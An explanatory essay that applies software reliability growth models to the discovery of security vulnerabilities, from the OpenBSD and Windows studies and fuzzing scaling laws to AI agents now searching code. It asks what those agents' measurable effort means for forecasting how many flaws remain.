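# Forecasting AI-driven vulnerability discovery with software reliability growth models

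## Software flaws and the models that count them

A software reliability growth model is a formula for the expected number of defects found in a program after a given amount of testing. Engineers have fitted such formulas since the early 1970s, usually to decide when they can stop testing and release the software. They plot the running count of defects, choose the curve that best matches it, and extend the curve to estimate how many defects remain and how much work it will take to find the next one. "Growth" refers to the program's reliability, which rises as people find and repair defects.

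Some software defects are also security vulnerabilities, and researchers have used reliability growth models to study how people find them. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) cites a figure that about 31% of breaches start with a software vulnerability. The effort that goes into finding vulnerabilities is hard to measure, however. In *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security*, Ozment (2007) noted that many of the people who find them work outside the company that made the software, so nobody knows how many people are looking, how skilled they are or how many hours they spend. He thought this problem was unlikely ever to go away. AI systems that search code remove much of it, because whoever runs one can measure the effort in tokens, machine hours or dollars.

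### What searchers look for, and how

A vulnerability, or flaw for short, is a software defect that an attacker could use to break a security rule, such as a rule that one user may not read another user's files. Reliability engineers distinguish the fault (the wrong piece of code) from the failure (the misbehaviour that follows when some input reaches that code). Every flaw is a fault, but many faults do not affect security. Under Ozment's definition, each instance of a mistake is a separate flaw, so if a developer copies a faulty routine into another file, the program has two flaws. Public databases do not apply any such rule consistently, and two people who count differently can draw quite different curves from the same history.

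An exploit is a working program or input that uses a vulnerability. Writing an exploit is a separate task from finding the vulnerability, and growth models count only the finding. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. Either nobody has found it or somebody has and has not reported it, and the maintainers cannot tell which.

Fuzzing is the older automated way to search for software flaws. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and records the ones that make it fail, typically by crashing or hanging. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, 2026) used fuzzing to compare AI-written versions of ten Linux utilities with the human-written originals. The AI-written code usually did as well or better, with fewer memory errors but more infinite loops. Fuzzing doesn't require any understanding of the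 program, but it detects only failures with obvious symptoms.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it open files, run programs and act on the results. *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, breaks the work into steps. The agent reads the source code, infers what input would reach a suspicious place, builds and runs that input, and corrects its approach from the result. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* reports that agents do best when people arrange these steps into a structured workflow, and worse when asked for the vulnerabilities in one go. In August 2025 the finalists of AIxCC, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, used systems that relied heavily on language models to find 18 zero-days in widely used open-source software.

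Agents also find the same thing more than once. When *SWE-Test* let five combinations of model and supporting software run for 12 hours each, they made 18 detections, which came to 13 distinct bugs once the duplicates were gone. A discovery curve plots distinct flaws against search effort, so the 13 is the number that belongs on it. (Thirteen bugs across six programs is about two per program, which is far too few to fit any curve to. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, suggested a component of at least 5,000 lines with five faults per thousand lines, or about 25 faults.)

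### Jelinski-Moranda and Goel-Okumoto: a finite total

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the first growth models in 1972. Picture a program with N defects. Every defect turns up at the same rate φ per unit of search effort, and whoever finds one removes it on the spot. At the outset there are N defects to hit, so finds arrive at rate φN. After one find the rate is φ(N − 1), and while the searcher is waiting for the i-th find it is

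rate = φ(N − (i − 1)).

Tian (2023), in *Software Reliability and Safety*, describes the rate of finding defects as a step function that falls by the same amount, φ, with each discovery. The average wait for the next discovery is one divided by the rate. With N = 100 defects at the start and φ = 0.1, finding the first takes an average of 0.1 units of effort, the 51st takes 0.2, and the hundredth takes 10. Finding all 100 takes about 52 units on average, and the last defect accounts for nearly a fifth of that.

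To get from the staircase to a smooth curve, consider one defect by itself. Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, offers a justification that fits fuzzing rather well. Suppose the defect shows itself on a small share p of all possible inputs, and the tester draws inputs independently and at random. The chance that n inputs all miss it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, which is very nearly exp(−pn). Measured in units of effort, then, a defect escapes detection up to t with probability exp(−φt). The expected number found among N of them is

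m(t) = N(1 − exp(−φt)).

Goel and Okumoto arrived at the same curve in 1979 from the other direction. They wrote a for the expected total and assumed that the rate of finding is proportional to the expected number still undetected:

dm/dt = b(a − m).

The gap a − m therefore shrinks by the same proportion in every unit of effort. It starts at a, so after t units it is a·exp(−bt), and

m(t) = a(1 − exp(−bt)).

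The actual count follows a Poisson distribution with mean m(t), so its variance is also m(t). Pai (2013), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models*, notes that the two models are mathematically equivalent and differ mainly in how they treat the total number of defects, which is a fixed number N in one and an expected value a in the other. Miller shows that a single run of discovery times is not enough to tell the models apart. Since a codebase has only one history, treating them as one model does little harm to forecasting.

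For security, a is the number of flaws the searcher would find with unlimited effort. The parameter b serves as the detection probability, the chance that one unit of effort finds a particular flaw (strictly it is a rate, but for small values the two are almost equal). Once m flaws have been found, the marginal cost, meaning the effort needed to find the next one, is 1/(b(a − m)). It is twice its starting value when half the flaws have been found, ten times at 90%, and a hundred times at 99%. Somewhere between 90% and 99%, the searcher reaches saturation, where further effort finds almost nothing new.

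Musa and Ackerman give the example of a system test that produced 98 failures in about 11 hours of processor time. Fitting a finite model of the Goel-Okumoto form gives an estimated eventual total of 105 failures, with 95% confidence limits of 101 and 115. This narrow range is easy to misread because it covers only chance variation in that test run, not the possibility that the finite curve is the wrong model.

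### Musa-Okumoto: no finite total

Some defects are easier to find than others, which is good reason to doubt that curve. Nagel and Skrivan (1982), in *Software reliability*, tested this for NASA by repeatedly running the same software on independently generated inputs and estimating a failure rate for each error. The rates varied so widely that they declared many then-popular models invalid. *An experiment in software reliability*, a later NASA study of radar-tracking programs, reached the same result.

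If rates differ, the easy defects go first and the ones left behind are harder than average. Nagel and Skrivan saw a regular pattern in this too: the logarithm of the failure rate fell in nearly a straight line as the number of corrected errors went up. The model that Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, introduced has just that property. The rate of finding starts at λ0, and each find cuts it by a constant proportion:

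dm/dt = λ0·exp(−θm).

Multiply both sides by exp(θm) and integrate from zero effort and zero finds. This gives (exp(θm) − 1)/θ = λ0·t, and solving for m gives

m(t) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ0θt).

Here λ0 is the yield of this searcher's first unit of effort on code it has not searched before, and θ measures how quickly the code gets harder to search. At θ = 0.0118, each flaw found lowers the yield by about 1.2%, so the effort needed to find the next one doubles with about every 59 flaws found. The total number of flaws found grows logarithmically with effort and never levels off. Late in the search, each doubling of total effort adds about 59 more flaws.

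No program contains infinitely many flaws, so what is the formula describing? Miller's derivation makes this clearer than the calculus does. He starts with a collection of flaws, each with its own detection rate r, and adds up their chances of having appeared:

m(t) = sum over all flaws of (1 − exp(−r·t)).

Equal rates produce the finite curve, while the Musa-Okumoto curve comes from a population with a long tail of flaws with ever lower rates. With the parameters above, about 59 flaws have rates between one in a thousand and one in five hundred per unit of effort, about 59 more have rates between one in two thousand and one in a thousand, and so on for each further halving. In a real program the tail has to stop somewhere. Course slides from Colorado State University (2020) point out that the model holds as long as the count stays below the number of defects present at the start, and call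 the label "infinite-faults model" misleading. It would be fairer to read the missing total as an assumption that the searcher will run out of money before running out of flaws.

### Why early data cannot settle the total

A Goel-Okumoto curve with a = 100 and b = 0.1 and a Musa-Okumoto curve with λ0 = 10 and θ = 0.0118 both begin at ten flaws per unit of effort. A third curve, from the middle of Miller's family, comes from a model by Littlewood in which the total number of flaws is finite but detection rates vary from flaw to flaw. In its simplest form, the expected count is A·t/(t + β), which also starts at ten per unit when A = 184 and β = 18.4.

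| Search effort t | Goel-Okumoto (total 100) | Littlewood (total 184) | Musa-Okumoto (no total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| 10 | 63 | 65 | 66 |
| 50 | 99 | 135 | 164 |
| 500 | 100 | 177 | 347 |

Up to t = 5, the Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto curves never differ by more than about a quarter of a flaw. Random scatter at t = 5 is around six flaws either way, so finding 39 flaws is equally good evidence for a pool of 100, a pool of 184 and a pool with no finite limit. Miller makes the general point that, for data on a finite interval, there is "no sharp demarcation between infinite and finite event models".

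The forecasts differ even more in the effort needed to find each flaw than in the number of flaws. At t = 5, all three models predict that finding the next flaw will take about 0.16 units of effort. At t = 50, it takes 15 units under Goel-Okumoto, 1.4 under Littlewood and 0.7 under Musa-Okumoto. Someone who fitted Goel-Okumoto at t = 5 would plan for 61 remaining flaws and expect to have found nearly all of them by t = 50. If Musa-Okumoto were correct, the same work would find about 125 flaws between t = 5 and t = 50, and would still be finding more than one per unit of effort at the end.

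The curves eventually separate with more searching. By t = 20 the two extreme forecasts are 86 and 103, a gap somewhat larger than the scatter. In practice the difference is harder to detect, because analysts do not hold the early parameters fixed. When the count exceeds the forecast, they will naturally refit the finite model with a larger total, and it will match the data again for a while. A total that rises at every refit is a sign that the rates are unequal.

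### What the models take for granted

All three formulas rest on assumptions that were reasonable for a test laboratory and are much less so for security.

A unit of effort has to mean the same thing along the whole curve. Musa and Ackerman insisted on processor time rather than calendar time because software fails only when it runs. Ozment's objection about uncounted human searchers concerns the same problem, as does the S-shaped logistic curve that Alhazmi and Malaiya proposed for vulnerabilities, which allows for a slow start while people learn a new product. The effort of AI searchers is recorded, but the meaning of the unit can still change. A dollar buys more tokens after a price cut, and a newer model may accomplish more per token than the old one. A curve plotted against dollars across such a change combines different amounts of search effort that the growth model treats as equal.

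Defects also have to turn up independently of each other. Miller mentions programs in which two bugs interact and together cause more failures than the sum of what each causes alone. For security, the searcher's behaviour is a bigger problem, because a person who finds one careless memory copy will look for others by the same developer, and finds come in clusters. Ozment tried counting each obvious cluster as one detection event in his data on the OpenBSD operating system. Some types of discovery still depended on one another, so he did not fit a discovery model to that data. Miller's justification for the exponential also required inputs drawn at random, and he warned that it can fail when the inputs change in a nonrandom way or depend on earlier ones. A simple fuzzer comes close to drawing inputs at random, but an agent that reads the code and adjusts after each attempt does not. Only data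 can show whether the agent's discovery curve has the same shape anyway.

According to Lyu and Trivedi, conventional models assume that repair takes negligible time and always works. Slow repair has little effect on the count, since one can ignore repeat sightings of a flaw already on the list, as Musa and Ackerman do. But it leaves the people running the software seriously exposed until the fix arrives. Bad repair makes the forecast less accurate, because a patch that introduces a new flaw adds to the pool of flaws that the model assumes is shrinking.

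The models describe a fixed program, but maintainers of real software add features every week, and the new code adds flaws while the search goes on. The National Research Council's *Software Reliability Growth* (2015) concludes that the models are of "at best, limited use" for predicting the reliability of software still in development. Its main reason is that corrections sometimes introduce defects, so reliability does not improve steadily. It adds that the same system will show different reliability under different patterns of use.

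This criticism applies most strongly to long-term forecasts for a changing product. The formulas fit a single search campaign much better if it has a known searcher, measured effort, and a frozen copy of the codebase, and AI makes such campaigns cheap to run. Detection rates would still be unequal in these campaigns, and finds would still cluster.

### The latent pool and the reachable pool

The National Research Council's point about patterns of use also applies to security, where it changes what the total in these models refers to. Reliability engineers use the term operational profile for the inputs a program receives and their frequencies. Attackers deliberately supply inputs that ordinary users never would. Ozment observed that a new technique for finding flaws has the same effect as widening the operational profile, because people start trying inputs that nobody had been trying, and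 the count of flaws may jump.

The latent pool is all the flaws in a codebase that nobody has yet found, and the reachable pool is the part of it that a given searcher could find with unlimited effort. For example, a program might let any user open any other user's private records without crashing or hanging. A fuzzer that detects only crashes and hangs has zero probability of finding this flaw, however many machines run it. An agent that reads the code and infers that the records are meant to be private has some chance of finding it.

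When an analyst fits the Goel-Okumoto model to one searcher's finds, the parameter *a* estimates the total number of flaws that searcher can find. The code may contain many more, and the analyst couldn't tell from this data. A flat curve is evidence that the searcher has found nearly all the flaws it can, but only weak evidence that the code is free of flaws.

More compute moves a searcher along its curve, while improving the searcher may change the curve itself. If the improvement only doubles b, the old searcher could match the new one with twice the effort. If it raises a, no amount of effort would let the old searcher find as many flaws as the new one eventually can. Suppose one searcher has a = 100 and b = 0.1, as before, and another has a = 250 and b = 0.02. After 5 units of effort, the first has found 39 flaws and the second 24, so a short benchmark would rank the first higher. After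 50 units, the first has found 99 and the second 158.

"Searcher" here has to mean the whole system, including the tools and workflow around the model. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) studied agents on commercial software available only as compiled programs, and its experiments led to the discovery of 39 zero-days in Windows services and drivers. General-purpose agents were nearly as good as specialised ones at spotting candidate flaws, but they struggled to validate them by producing an input that demonstrates the flaw under a debugger. With the study's purpose-built tools, they became competitive at validation as well. A curve that counts only validated flaws would have shifted with no change to the underlying model, and an analyst who had identified the searcher only by the model's name could not have explained the shift.

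## OpenBSD and Windows: growth models tested on security flaws

The first people to fit growth models to security flaws knew almost nothing about the searchers, because they worked from public databases, which record when someone reported a flaw but not how long anyone had been looking. They wanted to know whether the searching made software safer fast enough to justify the effort.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, argued in 2004 that the data gave no good reason to think so. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. If she reports it, the vendor issues a patch, but attackers learn of the flaw at the same moment and break into machines whose owners are slow to install the patch. Call the cost of those break-ins Cpub. If she keeps quiet, there is no cost unless an attacker finds the same flaw independently, which happens with probability p. That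 attacker then uses it in secret for a while, at a cost Cpriv, before it becomes public and the first cost follows anyway. Reporting lowers the expected damage only if

p(Cpriv + Cpub) > Cpub.

If secret use does half as much damage as public use, p has to exceed two thirds.

The value of p depends on how fast searching depletes the pool of flaws. If years of work barely shrink the pool, two searchers will seldom find the same flaw, and p is close to zero. This reasoning assumes that every undiscovered flaw is equally likely to be found next. If some flaws are much easier to find than others, the one the researcher has just found is probably an easy one, and an attacker is more likely to find it too. Rescorla conceded that it was more realistic to assume a few obvious flaws that people do rediscover and a large remainder that hardly shrinks.

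To measure depletion, he downloaded the May 2003 version of ICAT, a US government index of known flaws. He picked four releases with enough entries to analyse: Windows NT 4.0 (111 flaws), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). He counted the flaws reported in each quarter after release and fitted both a straight line and the Goel-Okumoto exponential. None of the four showed a statistically significant decline, and the exponential fit failed for Windows NT. He then grouped flaws from all the programs by the year they first appeared, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only in the 1999 group.

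Pooling all 1,391 flaws he could date did produce a downward curve, with a half-life of about 2.8 years on his fitted exponential. (Elsewhere he gives 2.5 and about 3.5 years.) That figure overstates how fast flaws are depleted, because a program released in 2000 could not have yielded a five-year-old flaw by 2003. Even so, he argued that harm years from now counts for less than harm today. At a discount rate of 3% a year, reporting is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker does at least 12% more harm than discovery by a researcher, which he doubted. He suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to patching and recovery.

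Rescorla reported only that he had failed to find depletion. His estimates were too imprecise to show that there was none. For Solaris, the fitted time constant was about 12 years with a standard error of nearly nine, which is compatible with both quite rapid depletion and almost none. He also had no measure of search effort other than the number of flaws found, which was what he was trying to explain.

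### OpenBSD 2.2: 68 finds or 79 flaws

In *Software Security Growth Modeling*, Ozment (2005) thought the ICAT database was part of the problem. It often omitted older affected versions, so flaws could look younger than they were. He chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers audit their code for security and publish every change. For each known flaw, he read back through the source code to find when it was introduced and when the developers repaired it. He kept only flaws already present when version 2.2 came out in December 1997, and followed them for 54 months. Because he ignored code added later, the number of flaws left to repair could only fall.

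Ozment then had to decide what counts as one flaw. People often found several related flaws together, and outside suppliers sometimes fixed several flaws in a single update. He did the count twice, once with each flaw counted separately and once with each group counted as one.

| | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | Jan–May 2002 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related flaws grouped as one find | 19 | 17 | 17 | 13 | 2 | 68 |
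| Every flaw counted separately | 24 | 18 | 22 | 13 | 2 | 79 |

Ozment fitted seven growth models to each series and checked how well each one predicted the next gap between finds. All seven failed on the series of 79 separate flaws, but three passed on the series of 68 grouped finds. The best was Musa's logarithmic model, also called Musa-Okumoto, which sets no limit on the total number of flaws. Its estimated rate of discovery fell from 0.059 finds a day at the start to 0.031 at the end. Ozment reported an expected wait of 42.5 days for the next flaw and concluded that people had found 58.4% of the flaws in the release.

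The 58.4% is based on what Ozment calls the purification level, which reaches 1 when a program has no vulnerabilities. It cannot be the 68 finds as a share of all vulnerabilities, because Musa's model sets no total. Ozment cites a source for the formula but does not print it. The level may measure how far the rate of finding vulnerabilities has dropped from its starting value. This roughly fits the geometric model, another of the three that passed, whose rate fell 52%, from 0.062 to 0.030, and whose reported level is 50.5%. But the rate in Musa's model fell only 47%, which does not match 58.4%. The 42.5 days also seem inconsistent with that model's rate of 0.031 a day, which implies a wait of about 32 days, close to the 33 and 34 days that the other two models gave.

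The fitted curve has no upper limit, so 58.4% does not mean that 68 of about 116 flaws had been found and 48 remained. Ozment's two rates and the 68 flaws found imply θ = 0.0095. With that value, the curve passes 116 flaws nearly ten years after release, when it still predicts a new flaw about every seven weeks.

### A test too weak to settle the trend

Ozment also ran a simpler check that does not depend on any growth model. If finds arrive at a constant rate over a period T, their average date should fall near the middle of the period. The Laplace test measures how far the average strays from the middle, in units of its standard error:

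u = (average find time − T/2) / (T/√(12n)),

where n is the number of finds. A value below −1.96 indicates a declining rate at the 95% level. The 68 grouped finds did not reach it. Working from the yearly totals, the average find came about 24 months after release and the midpoint was 27 months, which makes u roughly −1.5. A constant rate remained possible, and a program that gives up its flaws at a constant rate shows no sign of running out. Ozment called his results inconclusive.

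He was right to, though the test was unlikely to settle the matter. If his fitted curve were exactly correct, the expected value of u would also be about −1.5, and a test on 68 finds would detect the decline only about one time in three, even though the rate had almost halved.

The missing record of effort was a more serious problem. Ozment thought that many more people were hunting for flaws in 2002 than in 1997, and an increase in searchers can completely hide depletion. If searchers find exactly 20 flaws a year from a pool of 100 equally findable ones, only 20 are left after four years, yet the yearly count stays the same. This requires only about three times as much effort in the fourth year as in the first. Ozment therefore expected his estimates to make OpenBSD look less secure than it was.

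### "Milk or Wine": the decline appears

*Milk or Wine*, published by Ozment and Schechter in 2006, followed OpenBSD for seven and a half years, starting from version 2.3, released in May 1998. It grouped related flaws as before and counted 140, of which 87 were "foundational", meaning they were already in the code at the start. People reported 58 foundational flaws in the first half of the study and 28 in the second (these add up to 86, not 87). With more data, the Laplace test now showed a significant decline by the end of the sixth year, and one of seven growth models passed, again Musa's. In that model, the rate fell from 0.051 to 0.024 flaws a day, and the purification level was 67.6%.

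The longer series allows a rough check of Ozment's 2005 curve on data not used to fit it. Extended from May 2002 to November 2005, the curve predicts about 33 more finds, while a constant rate predicts about 53. Ozment and Schechter's table shows 29 foundational flaws found and fixed in that time. The comparison is inexact because their pool is slightly larger, including flaws added between versions 2.2 and 2.3. The result is still strong evidence against a constant rate and some support for the logarithmic curve, at least over three and a half years and with similar searchers.

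The decline was slow. Half of the reported foundational flaws had survived for at least 2.6 years after the release of version 2.3. Each release also brought new flaws, so anyone running the latest OpenBSD benefited less than they would have from the decline in foundational flaws alone. The developers dealt with roughly eight foundational flaws per release cycle over the first seven cycles, which lasted about six months each, and four per cycle over the next eight. The number for all flaws, old and new, fell only from about ten per cycle to a little over eight.

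Code unchanged since 2.3 made up 61% of the final version, and 62% of the flaws were foundational, so flaws were about as common in the old code as in the rest. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became more secure with age, but newer code was not necessarily more secure than older code.

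### Windows and the S-shaped curve

Alhazmi and Malaiya, at Colorado State University, tried to build the missing effort into the curve itself. Few people examine a new operating system at first. Attention grows as more people install it and fades when a successor arrives. In Alhazmi and Malaiya, in *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process*, the cumulative number of flaws, Ω, follows

dΩ/dt = AΩ(B − Ω).

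The factor B − Ω is the number still to be found, as in Goel-Okumoto. The extra factor Ω stands in for growing attention, on the assumption that attention rises along with the number of flaws already known. The solution is an S-shaped logistic curve,

Ω(t) = B / (BC·exp(−ABt) + 1),

where C fixes the starting point. An earlier fit of theirs to Windows 98 gave A = 0.004873, B = 37.7328 and C = 0.5543. With t in months, as in their other fits, that curve is steepest about 17 months after release, at 1.7 flaws a month, and reaches 95% of its limit by month 33.

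B is the total number of flaws that people will ever find. The model's estimate for Windows 98 is about 38, but Rescorla's uncleaned list from May 2003 already had 47 entries for that system. The two counts probably followed different rules, but a forecast of the total is of little use if changing the counting rule can push the actual number above it.

B may also be low because searchers found all the flaws they could, or because they moved on to the next version of Windows. The equation cannot separate these two causes. In the second case, B reflects interest in the product, and the code could still hold any number of flaws.

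Alhazmi and Malaiya compared their logistic curve with four other models on three systems. For Windows 95, which was near the end of its life, only the logistic curve passed. It put the limit at 49 flaws, just under the 50 already known. For Windows XP, which was at most three and a half years old and had 88 known flaws, nearly every model passed. The logistic fit implied an eventual total of 107.5, and the exponential fit implied 5,629, about fifty times as many. The model with the best score treated the finding rate as a straight line and had no limit. The count of known flaws was still rising almost in a straight line, and such early data give no basis for predicting where the curve will bend.

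These fits call for caution for two further reasons. The exponential model's total was about 5,629 for all three systems, which suggests that the fitting routine hardly moved it from a starting guess. The tests also used cumulative counts. Each month's count includes all the earlier ones, so neighbouring errors are strongly related, and an ordinary chi-square test can make a smooth curve look much better than it is. Rescorla fitted the number of new flaws in each quarter, which may partly explain why he found so little while Alhazmi and Malaiya found fits with P-values close to 1.

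### Effort, clusters and changing code

By 2007 Ozment had become a critic of the whole approach, including his own work. In *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Ozment, 2007), he called most work at the time theoretically unsound. He pointed out that a good fit is necessary but not sufficient for a forecasting model, and that Rescorla had not tested predictions at all.

He knew of no vulnerability database that recorded search effort, so he concluded that a model could at most describe discovery under the conditions of the period its data came from. If those conditions change, the model is unreliable.

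Ozment found that vulnerability discoveries in OpenBSD were partly dependent on one another even after he grouped them. Gopalakrishna and Spafford had found the same in five widely used server programs, where discoveries of some, but not all, types of vulnerability clustered. Ozment advised testing for independence first and dropping the models where the data fail that test.

His third criticism was that the code being modeled kept changing. One study from the Colorado group had combined versions 4 and 5 of Microsoft's IIS web server into a single series, and versions 1 and 2 of Apache into another. New flaws were entering those programs while people removed the old ones, so the curve did not describe a fixed pool of flaws. Splitting the data by major version did not solve this, because smaller updates also bring new features. Tracing each flaw to its origin, as he had done for OpenBSD, solves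 the problem but takes a great deal of manual work.

Two models from the Colorado group had already addressed parts of the problem. In 2005 Alhazmi and Malaiya replaced calendar time with usage, meaning the number of computers running a system multiplied by the time they ran it. The fit was very good, but usage figures are hard to collect. Ozment saw no evidence that they reflect how much people search for flaws, since the share of users who do so can differ between products and change from year to year.

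The other model used the number of flaws per thousand lines of code in earlier releases to set bounds on B. Windows 95 had 50 known flaws in 15 million lines, so the same density would give Windows XP, with 40 million lines, about 133. That is at least enough to rule out a B of 5,629. The Colorado group tested predictions on Windows 2000, Windows XP and Red Hat Linux 7.1, and reported that accuracy improved as data accumulated and that bounds of this kind improved it significantly. But a forecast is most useful early, when there is little data, and the bounds assume that people will search the new release much as they searched the old one.

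Evidence from other programs suggests how much this assumption matters. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) analysed a decade of flaws in open and closed software and found that factors outside the software affected the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality did. *Software Security Economics* found no evidence in Mozilla, the Apache web server or Tomcat of the falling rate of fixes that diminishing returns should produce. The decline found in OpenBSD may therefore be partly due to its unusual developers or to the unusually careful data.

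### OpenBSD again, with a new kind of searcher

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) records the effort spent on a 2026 search for vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, in which a team at Anthropic ran its language model Claude Mythos Preview about a thousand times on the system. In each run of their standard set-up, the team gives the model the source code and a working copy of the program in an isolated environment and asks it to find a vulnerability. They point each run at a different file so that the runs don't all find the same thing. The model first ranks the files by how likely they are to contain flaws, and the runs start from the top of the list. A final run then checks each report and discards the trivial ones.

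The thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total. They found a 27-year-old flaw that would let a remote attacker crash an OpenBSD machine, which was the most serious result, and several dozen others. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. If "several dozen" means 40, the average cost was at most about $500 per finding. Calculating the marginal cost would require the order in which distinct findings appeared, and Anthropic published only the totals. Even with the order, the ranking of files would complicate the curve, since later runs went to less promising ones.

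The old flaw was in OpenBSD's code for selective acknowledgement, or SACK, which lets a computer tell a sender exactly which pieces of a transmission have arrived. A developer added that code on 17 November 1998, nearly a year after version 2.2 came out, and OpenBSD's list of changes for version 2.5 includes it as new. The flaw was therefore not in version 2.2 or among those that Ozment's 58.4% referred to, nor was it foundational in "Milk or Wine". Ozment and Schechter had traced six flaws to version 2.5, and this one brings the total to at least seven.

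The flaw might not have entered their count even if somebody had found it in time. OpenBSD (2026) issued a patch on 25 March, noting that invalid SACK data could crash the kernel, the core of the operating system. heise online's *OpenBSD 7.9* questioned whether the flaw was as dramatic as Anthropic had suggested, and noted that the developers had labelled the patch a reliability fix. Ozment had built his list from OpenBSD's own web page and public vulnerability databases, so a crash that the developers regarded as a reliability problem would have been on the list only if one of those sources had recorded it as a vulnerability.

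It is a coincidence that the several dozen other findings are close in number to the 48 flaws that a literal reading of 58.4% leaves undiscovered. Anthropic did not say how old those findings were or how many the developers had accepted as vulnerabilities, and the code it searched contained almost three decades of additions. According to OpenBSD's release notes for version 7.6, from 2024, every file from the project's first commit had by then been modified or replaced. A modified file can still contain old lines, so some flaws from 1997 may survive, but the set of flaws that Ozment was estimating is no longer intact.

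Finding very old flaws would not contradict his model either. Extended to March 2026, the 2005 logarithmic curve still predicts about three finds a year in the code of version 2.2, if people were still searching it at the old pace. Old flaws in that code would be evidence only against the idea that almost none are left.

The SACK flaw, a serious defect, remained in OpenBSD's networking code for 27 years while its developers and many outsiders were looking for such defects. Their slow rate of reports was a poor guide to what a different searcher would find there. One flaw is not enough to establish how poor a guide it was in general.

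It is now practical to test the 2005 estimate directly. Someone could run an agent on the unaltered source code of OpenBSD 2.2 and record each new flaw against the number of runs. They would exclude the 79 flaws Ozment already knew about, because the agent may have read about them in training. Finding more than 48 new flaws, counted by Ozment's grouping rule, would refute the literal reading of 58.4%.

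## Fuzzing campaigns: what more machines buy

Fuzzing provides the record of search effort that Rescorla and Ozment lacked. A fuzzer logs how many inputs it has run and when each crash occurred, so researchers can plot flaws found against inputs run without guessing how many people were looking.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used such logs to work out what a tester gains by adding machines. They spent more than four years of processor time running two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs. Both are "greybox" fuzzers: they watch which parts of the code each input reaches, keep any input that reaches somewhere new, and make further inputs by altering the ones they kept. (A black-box fuzzer learns nothing about the inside of the program.)

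| Collection | Programs | Fuzzer | Length of each run | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software | 263 | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 4 |
| Fuzzer Test Suite, programs with known vulnerabilities | 25 | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 20 |
| Other open-source programs | 6 | AFL | 96 hours (90 days for one) | 10 |

Four of their measures concern coverage, or how much of the code the inputs have exercised. For LibFuzzer they counted the branches reached and also "features", which distinguish a branch that ran once from one that ran many times. For AFL they counted the inputs worth keeping and measured the share of its internal coverage map that had been filled. The other two measures concern flaws. In the Fuzzer Test Suite they counted how many of the 25 programs had had their known vulnerability found, and in OSS-Fuzz they counted how many runs had ended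 in a crash. LibFuzzer stops at its first crash, so both counts add up first finds across many programs, and neither gives a discovery curve for a single codebase.

Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by taking the log of one machine and dividing every time stamp by the number of machines. Eight machines running for 45 minutes therefore produce the same data as one machine running for six hours. This assumes that machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead.

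Under their second law, twice as many machines find the same flaws in half the time. In OSS-Fuzz, one machine needed almost six hours to make 166 runs crash, and 512 machines would need less than a minute. The way they simulated the machines guaranteed this result.

The first law, the main finding, is that in a fixed time each doubling of machines adds roughly the same number of new vulnerabilities, so each additional one needs exponentially more machines. In eight-minute campaigns on the Fuzzer Test Suite, going from one machine to 32 added about four vulnerabilities. A straight line against the logarithm of the number of machines accounted for 97% of the variation, and for more than 98% in OSS-Fuzz. With AFL, the number of useful inputs grew more slowly than the law predicts for three of the six programs, and on the network tool Wireshark 64 machines filled no more of the coverage map in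 45 minutes than eight did.

These percentages are less impressive than they look. The counts are cumulative, which makes any smooth curve seem to fit better, as it did in the Windows studies. The OSS-Fuzz line also covers only three doublings, from one machine to eight, and a slightly bent curve would look straight over such a short range. In the longest run, on the library libxml2, coverage suddenly picked up. When Böhme and Falk let AFL continue for three months, they got two straight segments instead of one, and a forecast from the first would have missed the second.

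Real machines would also do worse than hypothetical ones. In a preliminary test, 32 greybox fuzzers that did not share their useful inputs scaled little better than 32 black-box fuzzers.

### Why the next flaw costs so much more

Miller argues that if each random input triggers a flaw with probability p, the chance that n inputs find it is about 1 − exp(−pn). For a flaw that one input in a million triggers, that chance is about 10% after 100,000 inputs, 63% after a million, and 99.995% after ten million. Early on, doubling the inputs nearly doubles the chance, so extra machines are good value for finding one particular flaw.

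New flaws take many inputs to find because very few of them are likely to turn up at any given stage of a campaign. Let p be the probability that a single input triggers a particular flaw. After n inputs, the fuzzer has almost certainly found every flaw with p well above 1/n and is very unlikely to have found any given flaw with p well below it. The flaws it is now finding therefore have p of about 1/n, and running ten times as many inputs extends the search through only one more tenfold range of probability.

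Suppose there are ten flaws in each tenfold range of the probability that a single input triggers a flaw. Going from a million to ten million inputs extends the search from flaws triggered by one input in a million to those triggered by one in ten million, which adds ten flaws. Finding twenty more takes another hundredfold increase, to a billion inputs.

The calculus is short. Ten flaws per tenfold range means that the number with probabilities between p and p + dp is k·dp/p, where k = 10/ln 10, or about 4.3. Each undiscovered flaw contributes p to the current rate of finding, so

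dm/dn = ∫ p·exp(−pn)·(k/p) dp = k ∫ exp(−pn) dp ≈ k/n.

The total therefore grows as k·ln(n), and finding the next flaw takes n/k inputs, a number proportional to the inputs already run. This is the later part of the Musa-Okumoto curve, and it lasts as long as flaws remain beyond the frontier. Böhme and Falk note that the law fails if all flaws are equally likely to turn up, in which case a moderate increase in effort finds nearly all of them.

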